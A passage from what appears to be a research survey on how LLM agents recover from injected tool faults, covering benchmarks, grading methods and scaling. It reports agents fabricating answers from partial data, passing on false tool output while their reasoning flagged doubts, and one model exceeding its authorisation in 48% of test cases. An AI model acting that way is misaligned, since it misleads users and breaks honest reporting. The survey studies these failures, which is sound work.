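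In Kraishan's experiments, timeout faults fired in 99% of the runs meant to have them, but missing-tool faults fired in only 71% and renamed-parameter faults in 74%, because those two fire only if the agent calls a particular tool. Kraishan excluded the runs in which the fault never fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. This avoids counting a run as a recovery when there was nothing to recover from, but it can introduce a different bias.

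Suppose the sales agent goes wrong before the email call in 30 of 100 clean runs and succeeds in the other 70. In another 100 runs, the tester makes the first email call fail. Again only 70 runs get that far, and the agent recovers in 63 of them. The fair comparison is between the 70 runs in each set that reached the email call. All 70 succeeded in the clean set and 63 succeeded with the fault, so the fault lowered success by 10 points, from 100% to 90%. If the tester drops the 30 runs in the second set that never reached the fault but keeps all 100 clean runs, the fault appears to have raised success by 20 points, from 70% to 90%.

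Timing can also distort comparisons between fault types. Kraishan's timeouts typically occurred at the second step and the missing-tool faults at the fifth, so a difference in their results may partly reflect how much work the agent had already done.

Even when a fault occurs, the agent may have no way to notice it in time. If a tool falsely reports that it has changed a reservation, the agent can find out only by looking the reservation up. He et al. examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. In 17 runs, the evidence appeared before the agent first used the information, so the agent may have ignored evidence that was already there. In the other 27, the evidence appeared afterwards, so the agent's mistake was at most a failure to check.

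### Impossible tasks and simulated tools

A fault can also make a task impossible. All three of ToolMisuseBench's scripts scored zero on tasks with authorization faults or rate limits. The scripts may have been too simple or the tasks may have been impossible, and the scores don't show which.

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* reports a check that every task was valid without faults, but this doesn't establish that the task can still be solved once the fault is in place. A stronger check is to find at least one permitted sequence of actions that solves the faulted task. He et al. apply a similar rule to evidence, accepting a fault only if the agent could discover through normal calls that the information is false before using it. Impossible tasks can still be useful if the grader rewards an honest report that the task can't be done, as ToolMaze's does.

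Most of these tests use simulated tools, which make it easy to repeat a fault exactly and prevent real harm if the agent makes a mistake such as sending the wrong email. But simulated faults may be easier to handle than real ones. At Netflix, for example, Alvaro and colleagues found that requests often returned the standard success code even though the user saw an error. A simulator that returns the right error code for every failure would leave out such cases.

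The agent may be simulated too. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* used fixed rules in place of a live language model in its main experiment of 9,000 runs, and used a live model in only 330 further runs. Its main results therefore concern the software around the model.

Basiri and colleagues recommend experimenting on the live service because no test environment reproduces it fully. Live experiments are riskier with an agent that can delete files or move money. Mazumder and Lia advise developers to use AgentCheck only with read-only or isolated tools, since even the first, fault-free run makes real calls. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) compromises by using real operating-system calls behind a layer that injects the faults.

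### Grading the run

A program can easily check whether the right email went out, but detecting whether the agent noticed a problem is much harder to automate. Researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to do this. Kraishan first asked a judge to decide whether an agent had ignored a problem, acknowledged it, or noticed it and explained it away. The judge's agreement with a human was only 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.69 when the judge decided only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, so Kraishan based the findings on this two-label version.

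AgentCheck's judge agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but it labelled 55% of the DeepSeek agent's runs as treating faulty data as correct. The fixed rules failed only 15 of that agent's 120 runs (12.5%). Mazumder and Lia use the rules for the scores and treat the judge's figure as an upper limit. The rules can also be wrong, because they match specific patterns and can miss a failure that is worded differently.

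The choice of denominator can affect a measured recovery rate as much as the choice of grader. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* defines the recovery success rate as the share of detected failures that the system recovers from. If an agent detects ten of 100 faults and recovers from nine, its recovery rate is 90%, even if the 90 undetected faults all led to wrong answers. The paper therefore reports a separate rate for wrong answers that the system returns without detecting a problem.

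### Correcting for run-to-run variation

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) shows ordinary variation between runs in a system that ranks possible diagnoses of rare diseases. The researchers removed, one at a time, agents that ran after the ranking and so couldn't affect it. The share of 624 patients whose correct diagnosis was ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because the model produced a new ranking in each run.

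AgentCheck's results also vary between runs. Mazumder and Lia got identical results when they repeated 36 scenarios, and concluded that any difference between two runs comes from the fault. But the Llama agent scored 77 in the main comparison, while its results without any fix in the retry experiment add up to only 72. That five-point difference is more than a quarter of the 19 points that the retry added.

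This variation matters most when a tester uses one clean run as the standard. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered only if every field in the final state matched a clean run by the same model. Many clean runs would also fail this test, so Kraishan used the rate at which clean runs matched each other as the baseline. That rate was 58.3% in one group of runs and 78.1% in another with a different mix of models, so a baseline from one set of models may not suit another.

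Suppose a tester makes 200 comparisons of each kind:

| Comparison | Same final state |
|---|---|
| One clean run with another | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| A faulted run with a clean run | 120 of 200 (60%) |

Runs with an injected fault differ from a clean run 40% of the time, but not all of these differences are failures to recover, because clean runs differ from each other 35% of the time. The fault therefore accounts for a drop in agreement of only 5 percentage points, from 65% to 60%. With 200 independent comparisons of each kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 14, so the experiment can't establish whether the fault had an effect. A tester would need about 1,500 comparisons of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 5 points. If agreement had fallen to 40%, 200 would have been plenty.

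Agreement between runs is not the same as success, but we can estimate success rates from it if we assume that all correct runs end in the same state and wrong runs never match each other. Two clean runs then agree only if both are correct, so a clean success rate of p gives an agreement rate of p². If clean runs agree 65% of the time, p is about 0.81. A faulted run with success rate q agrees with a clean run at a rate of p × q, so 60% agreement puts q at about 0.74. The fault would then have lowered the success rate by about 6 percentage points.

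Comparing final states can count a wrong run as a recovery. If the sales agent queries the wrong month both with and without the fault, the two final states match. When the correct total is known, it is better to grade every run against it and compare success rates with and without the fault.

The runs should also cover many tasks. Ten runs on each of 20 tasks provide less information than one run on each of 200, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Kraishan's confidence intervals allow for this by resampling whole tasks rather than individual runs.

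## How far success falls when tools fail

In ToolMaze, the benchmark that divides faults into explicit or implicit and transient or permanent, agents lose anywhere from none to nearly all of their successes when tools fail. The loss depends on the kind of fault, whether the prompt mentions that tools can fail, and details of the test that have little to do with the model.

### How ToolMaze builds its tasks

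Zhu and colleagues started with 270 simulated tools that look up data, transform it or act on it, for example by booking a flight. A language model joined these into dependency graphs, in which each tool uses what earlier tools returned. A model then wrote a user request that would require those steps. Another model reconstructed the graph from the request alone, and the researchers kept the task only if the two graphs matched.

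This produced 400 base tasks, 100 at each of four levels:

- Level 1 is a single chain of tools with no alternatives.
- Level 2 has a step that the agent can carry out in more than one way.
- Level 3 has a sequence of tools that a different sequence can replace.
- Level 4 combines several such choices and takes 11 calls on average, compared with five to seven at the other levels.

Each task runs once without faults and once with each of the four kinds of fault, for a total of 2,000 instances. The fault affects whichever of the interchangeable tools the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. From level 2 upwards, another route remains available. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models from the first half of 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

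### Recovery rate and recovery cost

Besides the success rate, ToolMaze reports two measures of recovery. For a run τ, let pert(τ) be 1 if the agent met the fault, recov(τ) be 1 if it responded in a way that fits the fault, and succ(τ) be 1 if it completed the task. Each is otherwise 0. The recovery rate is

PRR = Σ recov(τ) · pert(τ) / Σ pert(τ)

The recovery rate is the share of runs that recovered, among those that encountered the fault. It can be well above the success rate. With the warning prompt described below, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 91% of explicit transient faults but completed 75.5% of those tasks.

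Recovery cost measures wasted calls. If c(τ) is the number of calls the agent made from the fault to the end, and c\*(τ) is the smallest number that would have been enough, then the cost of one run is

C(τ) = 1 − succ(τ) · c\*(τ) / max{c(τ), c\*(τ)}

Suppose the sales agent's query times out. It needs two more calls, one to repeat the query and one to send the email. If it makes four, the cost is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A failed run always costs 1. The overall figure is

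RC = (1/N) · Σ pert(τ) · C(τ)

where N counts all runs, including those that never met the fault.

Recovery cost is averaged over all runs, and a run that goes wrong before it reaches the fault counts as zero, so early failures lower the average. Under implicit permanent faults with the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-397B has a recovery cost of 69% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 has one of 92%, although Qwen completed only 2.25% of the tasks and Claude completed 6%. Every failed run that reached the fault counts as 1, so more than a quarter of Qwen's runs can't have reached it. ToolMaze's combined score includes recovery cost and, with the standard prompt, places this Qwen model above Claude, so the success rates are a safer guide.

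### Success with and without a warning

Zhu and colleagues ran the faulted tasks with two prompts. In the standard prompt, they told the agent to complete every part of the request using its tools. In the other, they warned that "Tools may occasionally fail or return unexpected data", asked the agent to consider whether each result makes sense, and mentioned that different combinations of tools may do the same job. They also told it to stop and report the problem if no tool could complete a step. The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed.

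| Model | Prompt | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 77.00 | 49.00 | 27.00 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| | Warning | 76.25 | 75.50 | 39.50 | 27.75 | 25.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 71.25 | 59.75 | 30.00 | 6.75 | 9.00 |
| | Warning | 68.75 | 65.25 | 42.50 | 43.25 | 34.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Standard | 69.75 | 68.00 | 34.75 | 12.00 | 9.75 |
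| | Warning | 68.00 | 71.25 | 46.75 | 25.50 | 19.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Standard | 42.00 | 42.25 | 18.75 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| | Warning | 44.50 | 48.75 | 24.00 | 9.50 | 6.00 |

According to the paper, the warning replaced the standard prompt only in the faulted runs. If so, the two fault-free figures for each model come from the same set-up, and the difference between them is ordinary variation. That difference is at most 3.5 points for any of the nine models, and most of the losses in the table are far larger.

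The exceptions are mainly explicit transient faults, which a retry clears. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B succeeded almost as often with these faults as without them, even when they weren't warned. Claude's success rate fell from 77% to 49% without a warning, but only to 75.5% with one. The warning's few lines of text can't have taught Claude how to repeat a call, so it was evidently already able to but often didn't unprompted.

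Part of the gain under permanent faults comes from the scoring. On the level 1 tasks no other route exists, so ToolMaze counts a run as a success only if the agent stops. The standard prompt doesn't include this rule, and its instruction to complete every sub-task arguably implies the opposite. Under explicit permanent faults, Gemini's success on these 100 tasks rose from 9% to 60% with the warning. On the other 300 tasks, where the agent had to find another route, Gemini's success was 37% with either prompt. DeepSeek gained 34 points on level 1 and about 5 on the rest, while Claude gained 15 and 12. For Gemini and DeepSeek, then, most of the gain came from the agent being told when to stop.

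Implicit faults caused the largest drops in success. With the standard prompt, none of the four models completed more than 12% of the tasks. The warning helped a great deal, especially for Gemini, but every model's success rate remained at least 25 percentage points below its rate without faults.

A flaw in ToolMaze's own software may have lowered some of these scores. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found that when a reply contains several tool calls, the software runs only the first but keeps the whole reply in the conversation. The model then treats the skipped calls as if they had run. This could cause failures with or without an injected fault, and would do the most harm to models that often write several calls at once.

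Dip and colleagues fixed the flaw and ran 180 of the tasks on seven other open-weight models, all but one from 2024 or 2025. With a prompt that included a checklist for inspecting results, the models completed an average of 55.5% of tasks without faults, 38.3% with explicit faults and 23.2% with implicit ones. The flaw therefore doesn't explain the general pattern, though it could still distort comparisons between the original nine models.

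### An earlier test with functions switched off

Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, had already found large drops in success in models from 2024. They tested only explicit permanent faults and always left the agent another way to solve the task.

The researchers built the test from Spider, a dataset that pairs ordinary questions with database queries. Some of these queries contain smaller queries. The researchers turned both the full queries and their parts into functions, so that an agent could answer a question with one function or by combining several others. The test had 830 questions and a library of 4,450 functions, which the agent had to search. In the runs with faults, the software disabled the first relevant function that the agent called. The agent then received an error message that the function was unavailable and that it should try a different one.

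| Model | Correct without faults | Correct with faults | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% |

The agents had been told plainly what had happened and what to do about it, so overlooking the fault can't explain these lost answers. They mainly struggled to find the other functions. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues removed the search and listed only the functions needed for each question, Qwen 2.5 lost very little accuracy. The loss grew as they added irrelevant functions to the list.

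Unclear questions also contributed to the losses. After the researchers clarified the questions, for example by specifying national or regional elections, Qwen 2.5 lost 33% of its correct answers to faults instead of 45%. Llama 3.3 also lost 33%, but its accuracy was lower than on the original questions, both with and without faults.

The newer models in ToolMaze sometimes did much better when they had to switch tools. On level 2 tasks with the standard prompt, explicit permanent faults lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's success only from 74% to 68%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 81% to 55%. The two tests use different tasks, so this only weakly suggests that some models have improved.

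### Does recovery lag behind as models grow?

Zhu and colleagues argue that recovery improves much more slowly with model size than performance on ordinary tasks does. They fitted straight lines to results from their six open-weight models, with total parameters on a logarithmic scale. For each tenfold increase in size, fault-free success rose by 17.85 points and the recovery rate by 4.88 points. The ratio of these two increases is their headline figure of 3.66.

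A model that is much better at the tasks is not necessarily much better at handling a fault. Of the six models, GLM-5.1 completed 76% of tasks when there were no faults and Qwen3.6-27B only 42%, yet their average recovery rates with the standard prompt were 30% and 29%.

It is unclear whether size is responsible, because the six models come from four developers and differ in their training as well as their size. The cleanest comparison is between the two Qwen3.5 models, which have 35 and 397 billion parameters and performed almost identically. With the standard prompt, they completed 41.5% and 42% of the fault-free tasks, and their recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. The steep line for ordinary tasks comes mostly from the gap between the Qwen models, which all score about 42%, and the larger models from other developers. That gap may partly reflect training, or how often each developer's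 models write several calls in one reply.

The two lines also differ in how much room they have to improve. The recovery rate is an average over four kinds of fault. Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model, recovered from 78% of explicit transient faults, so larger models could add at most 22 points there. On implicit faults, all six models stayed below 13% with the standard prompt. With one rate near the top of the scale and two near the bottom, the average can be almost flat even if models differ considerably on the fourth kind of fault.

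Averaged over the four faults with the standard prompt, however, the six models kept between 34% and 45% of their fault-free success. The two Qwen3.5 models kept 41% and 40%. By this measure, recovery did not clearly improve or fall behind.

*Hell or High Water* compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5, so each size comparison was between models from the same developer. Larger models generally answered more questions correctly, but models of every size lost accuracy when functions failed, and Wang and colleagues found that larger models were not generally more resilient. This supports the limited claim that making a model larger does not remove the problem.

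*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a general scaling rule look doubtful. The study added faults to existing tests of customer service and function calling, with a 40% chance of a fault on each call up to a fixed limit. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, success fell in 69 of 70 comparisons, by up to 46.7 points. Scores on the smallest sets ordinarily vary by roughly 5 to 7 points, so some of the smaller falls may be due to chance. Among three Qwen3 models, released in 2025, the scaling trend depended heavily on the tasks.

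| Qwen3 model | Retail service, no faults | Retail service, faults | Function calling, no faults | Function calling, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 67.0% | 41.9% | 26.0% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 70.2% | 49.1% | 39.5% | 19.0% |
| 235 billion | 72.7% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 26.0% |

On the retail tasks, moving to larger models raised success about three times as much with faults as without them (16.9 points versus 5.7). On function calling, it raised success about three times as much without faults as with them (33.5 points versus 11.5). The smallest model could already do most of the retail tasks when nothing went wrong, so larger models had more room to improve on the runs with faults. On function calling, larger models were much better at the tasks themselves, but success on a run with faults also requires recovering from them.

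Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026) argue in *Recoverability Has a Law* that recoverability is not an artifact of model scale. Their experiments provide little evidence on this point because they cover only four models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from different model families.

### Why the measured losses vary so much

Kraishan's results look much milder than ToolMaze's. After allowing for run-to-run variation, Kraishan found that only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, while timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values did not. The two studies conflict mainly over corrupted values and are fairly compatible on missing tools and timeouts. ToolMaze's explicit permanent faults also hurt every model in the table above, and some of its models lost almost nothing to transient ones.

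How far success falls probably depends in large part on which values are corrupted. ToolMaze used a language model to write its false results and instructed it to change the fields that later tools depend on, which is likely to spoil the rest of the task. If nothing later uses a false value, the outcome may stay the same, and a test that compares final states would record no loss.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) provides a more direct comparison. It tested four models from 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro and Qwen 3.7 Plus and Max, on 80 ToolMaze tasks from levels 3 and 4 with implicit faults. Even with a prompt that warned about faults, the models completed only 35 of 320 runs (10.9%). The two DeepSeek models completed 14 and 13 of their 80 runs each, and 13 and 14 when allowed to reason at greater length.

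The researchers then reran the same 80 tasks with the same models and put faults in the same tools, but modelled the faults on published reports of failures in a working agent system. The DeepSeek models now completed 67.5% and 65% of the tasks, so ToolMaze's very low scores on implicit faults don't show the effect of a typical wrong result. The higher scores somewhat overstate success. The agent passed on the corrupted value in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it, and roughly two thirds of those runs still counted as complete.

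How the harness reports a fault also affects how far success falls. In their main experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah added a note to suspicious results, naming the problem and listing tools the agent could use to recover, and success rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, a warning without the list gave no measurable improvement, and restoring the list raised success by 11.4 points, even though the agents could already call every tool on it. Some of the original loss therefore came from agents failing to consider an available alternative, much as in *Hell or High Water*. But 230 of the 320 runs with the note still failed.

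### Results on newer models

There is less evidence on models from the second half of 2026. Dip and colleagues tested three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. Each task asked how many records met two or three conditions. In the faulted runs, the catalogue might ignore one condition every time the agent queried it, and return a plausible but wrong count with no error message.

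| Model | Correct without faults | Wrong answers with faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.1% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7% | 59.0% |
| Average of seven open-weight models | 84.9% | 74.0% |

Sol, the most accurate of the three without faults, gave the most wrong answers with them, so newer and stronger models are not immune to implicit faults. However, this is an unusually hard test of recovery, because nothing in the false count itself shows that it is wrong. The agent has to ask further questions and notice that the answers are inconsistent, for example by counting the records that meet a condition and those that don't, then comparing the sum with the total.

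When the prompt told the GPT-5.6 models to run this check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% on average. Correct answers on the fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, which suggests that the models often gave no count even when the data were sound. Measuring only wrong answers would have made this look like excellent recovery.

Dip and colleagues also tested agents on nine real public research databases. The databases worked normally, but the documentation given to the agents had one filter name slightly wrong. The databases ignored the unknown filter and returned a count that was too high. With the right documentation, all three GPT-5.6 models answered every question correctly. With the wrong filter name, Sol and Terra gave wrong answers in 48.9% of runs and Luna in 75.6%, compared with an average of 89.8% for the seven open-weight models. Here the newer models did have an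 advantage over most of the older ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a test in which the model faced difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-6 Astra went beyond what it was authorised to do in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. This result doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra completes a task after a tool fails, since an agent that stopped at the first error would also score 0%.

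## Noticing that a result is wrong

In ToolMaze, implicit faults lowered success far more than explicit ones, but success rates don't show whether agents missed the implicit faults or noticed them and found no way around them. Two studies from late 2026 looked at this more closely. One examined what agents write after a fault, and the other checked whether their final answers are true.

### What agents write after a fault

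Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated services, such as travel booking and share trading, run as ordinary Python programs. The models were a pair from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an "instruct" model, which doesn't. Every model attempted each task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults. One pair repeated all its runs with a changed prompt, bringing the total to 1,920 runs.

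Three of the faults were explicit: a timeout, a missing tool, and an error message about an unknown parameter. The fourth was a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. A judge model then used the agent's next words to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told which runs contained a fault.

| What the agent received | Runs | Treated as a problem |
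|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Unknown parameter | 284 | 91.2% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of faults across the three explicit types. Timing can't explain the gap between this rate and the 58.8%, because timeouts and wrong values both typically occurred at the agent's second step.

The 58.8% probably overstates how often the agents noticed wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of the runs where the result was correct. If they raised false alarms equally often after wrong values, they noticed only about 44% of those values, since 0.268 + 0.732 × 0.44 is roughly 0.59. The same correction lowers the figure for explicit faults only to about 88%. But some of the wrong values may have been impossible to notice. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is clearly wrong,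 but a share price that is 20% too high may not contradict anything the agent has seen.

Noticing a fault did not guarantee recovery. Agents noticed a missing tool as often as a timeout, but only 39.9% of runs with a missing tool ended in the same state as a clean run. The baseline agreement between two clean runs was 63.3%. For the other three faults, agreement was 59% to 60%, within ordinary variation. Wrong values can look harmless by this measure, because an agent that only repeats a false account balance to the user doesn't change the environment.

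In the runs with a changed prompt, Kraishan told the two Claude Haiku 4.5 variants to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 60.6% of wrong values without this instruction and 59.6% with it. This null result covers only one sentence of instruction and one model family. ToolMaze's longer warning did improve success under implicit faults, but it also included the information that other tools might do the same job. Sun and colleagues found in *Tools Fail* (2024) that a short disclaimer helped models detect silent errors, but those models were asked to judge a single output. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may have less effect while the agent is carrying out a plan.

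### Partial data and fabricated answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford built RetryRealistic, the test environment used in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, to grade what agents tell the user. It has real files with real permissions, a small database, a local web server and a command line. The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks with up to nine kinds of fault, and planned a fault in 2,100 runs.

A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one. It labelled an answer "fabricated" if the agent stated as fact a value that was wrong or that its data did not support. An answer counted as an "honest failure" if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

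| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The two would score similarly on a benchmark that counted only successes, even though DeepSeek's failures would be much safer for a user.

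The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of the runs with partial data, compared with 15.3% after a permission denial and 6.1% when the database was locked. In one case, a file read returned only half the rows and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The rate for data that really were partial is probably higher than 38.3%, because in 84 of these runs the fault fired but changed nothing, for instance because the tool had returned only one row.

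These rates alone can't show that partial data cause fabrication, since different faults affect different tools and tasks. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on 27 tasks, changing only the returned content and keeping the tool, timing and persistence of the fault the same.

| Content returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
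| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data are unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Partial data more than doubled fabrication compared with a denial, which is good evidence that the content itself matters. DeepSeek V4's fabrication rate rose from 0% to 25%. The effect was small for Llama 3.1 8B, which fabricated in 33% of runs even after a denial.

The right-hand column shows that honest failures hardly changed. Agents that received a denial instead gave more correct answers, presumably because the message led them to try another source, whereas partial data gave them no reason to look for one. In the main experiment, by contrast, 78.1% of runs with a permission denial ended in honest failure and only 6.6% ended correctly, so a usable alternative was evidently much harder to find there.

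Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts bad data when it first receives it, doesn't retry or flag a problem, and bases its answer on that data. A rival explanation is that agents try repeatedly to recover, get confused, and invent something as they run out of steps.

The retry counts are weaker evidence for silent ingestion than they first seem. Among runs with permanent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, against 20.7% for those that repeated it at most once. But partial data never cause a visible failure, so every run with partial data falls into the second group. Among runs where access was denied, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

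A better test is whether agents repeated the call that returned bad data. Agents received partial or malformed data in 609 runs, and in 554 of them (91%) they repeated the call at most once. Of those 554 runs, 27.8% ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would not have produced the missing rows, because these faults persisted, so the lack of retries matters mainly as a sign that the agent suspected nothing. This sign is indirect, because an agent could doubt a result and use it anyway.

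### Agents that doubt a result and use it anyway

An agent over-trusts a tool when it relies on the tool's output despite good reason to doubt it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by giving 14 models false content from a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, or a program that did arithmetic. The models used plausible false content in 68.0% of runs with the search, 40.1% with the summaries and 35.5% with the arithmetic.

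Trusting a search result is reasonable when an agent can't answer the question itself, so the researchers separately analyzed the questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool. The models still adopted the false content in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of those cases. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading altered search results. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave up a correct answer 33% to 40% of the time.

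The agents had often noticed that something was wrong. Two Qwen3 models make their full reasoning available, and in the arithmetic runs where they gave the false number, that reasoning mentioned a conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time and included the correct number 73.0% and 64.2% of the time. Yet across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of all answers that used false content warned the user. The Qwen3 figures may not apply to every model. Reasoning summaries from two GPT models mentioned a conflict in under 14% of the arithmetic runs where those models gave the false number, but summaries can omit doubts.

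Dip and colleagues also found that agents often reported results despite being warned about them. In their catalogue test, a faulty service ignored part of a query and returned a plausible count. The harness sent extra queries to test whether the counts were consistent, and a judge model used the results to give the agent a verdict. The judge flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs, but the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those.

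| What happened when the count failed the check | Wrong answers, seven open-weight models |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The agent received a warning | 70.1% |
| The agent received a warning and could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The harness withheld the count | 1.7% |

The agents took warnings into account, since their average stated confidence was 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 on clean runs. They seem to have given a number mainly because they assumed they had to. Permission to abstain helped only when the agents also had evidence of a fault, as a similar prompt without the check left 73.3% of answers wrong. Withholding the count was much more reliable, though the agents then mostly answered "cannot be determined" rather than giving the right count.

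It isn't clear whether stronger models over-trust tools less. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally used less false content, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that could consult a graph neural network, a model trained to classify items using the links between them. The agents adopted the network's output wholesale, and stronger agents did so more completely.

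According to *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that benefited from reliable tools did worse with persistently misleading tools than with no tool feedback.

### Does reasoning help agents notice?

The two main studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps agents notice a wrong result, but they changed different things and measured different outcomes. Kraishan compared models from the same family and found that reasoning models noticed faults less often than instruct models, by 9.3 percentage points. In RetryRealistic, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning, and Kaynar and colleagues conclude that deliberation protects against silent ingestion.

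| | Kraishan | *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reasoning models with instruct models from the same family | The same four models with and without written reasoning |
| Main measure | Whether the agent's text treated a result as a problem | Whether the final answer was fabricated |
| Effect of more reasoning | Noticing fell by 9.3 points | Fabrication fell by 8.3 points |
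| Effect on recovery or correct answers | No clear change | No change (45.5% without reasoning, 45.6% with it) |

Kraishan's instruct models could still write out their thoughts between calls, and Kraishan prompted every agent to work step by step. That study therefore compares ordinary written reasoning with a longer, separate reasoning phase. RetryRealistic compares ordinary reasoning with none, because its agents without reasoning had to produce each action directly. Some reasoning could be much better than none even if extra reasoning adds little.

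How noticing is measured matters even more. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent's text treated it as a problem, so an agent that recognized a wrong value and changed its plan without saying why would count as not noticing. Reasoning models changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, which is consistent with their noticing faults without mentioning them.

The Qwen3 results also support this. In Kraishan's study, noticing dropped most for the Qwen pair, by 16.6 points. Yet Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models used less false content than the ordinary versions with all three tools. For the larger model, the rate was 19.2% with the reasoning version and 37.9% with the ordinary one on arithmetic, and 57.7% and 75.7% on search. The reasoning versions often included doubts in their reasoning but not in their answers.

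The studies are therefore compatible. Kraishan's result is better evidence about what agents report than about what they detect, although the reasoning models may really have missed more. The DeepSeek comparison is the weakest of the three, because the reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the harness never ran them.

Neither study found that reasoning led to more correct outcomes. In RetryRealistic, removing reasoning turned honest failures into fabrications and left the share of correct answers unchanged. Removing it also increased fabrication after explicit errors, where the agent had already received an error message, so some of the benefit of reasoning must come from admitting a known failure rather than noticing a hidden one. In *Outcome Monitors*, letting two DeepSeek models reason longer barely changed their success under implicit faults.

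### When sources contradict each other

A wrong result is easier to recognise if the agent has something to compare it with. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the underlying tables correct. For instance, a tool might report the highest revenue under the wrong shop, while the table still showed the right one. On 118 tasks, GPT-based agents in three software frameworks succeeded 92% to 99% of the time without the fault and 59% to 67% with it. Most of the tables had fewer than a dozen rows, so checking them would have taken little effort.

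A second attempt at the whole task helped even when agents weren't told to verify the first answer, because the fault normally occurred only once and the second attempt could get clean results. A check is useful only if it reaches a source that the fault hasn't affected. When Tao and Yin made the fault recur, some agents checked the result, received bad data again and adopted the wrong answer.

In other tests, the agent already has both pieces of conflicting information. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair and stop or ask for clarification on the other. In one example, a file's details gave its version as 2024, but the official registry gave 2025. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight reasons for stopping, and agents handled both tasks correctly in an average of 28%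 of those pairs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 40%. When the reason was a lack of suitable tools, the average was 67%.

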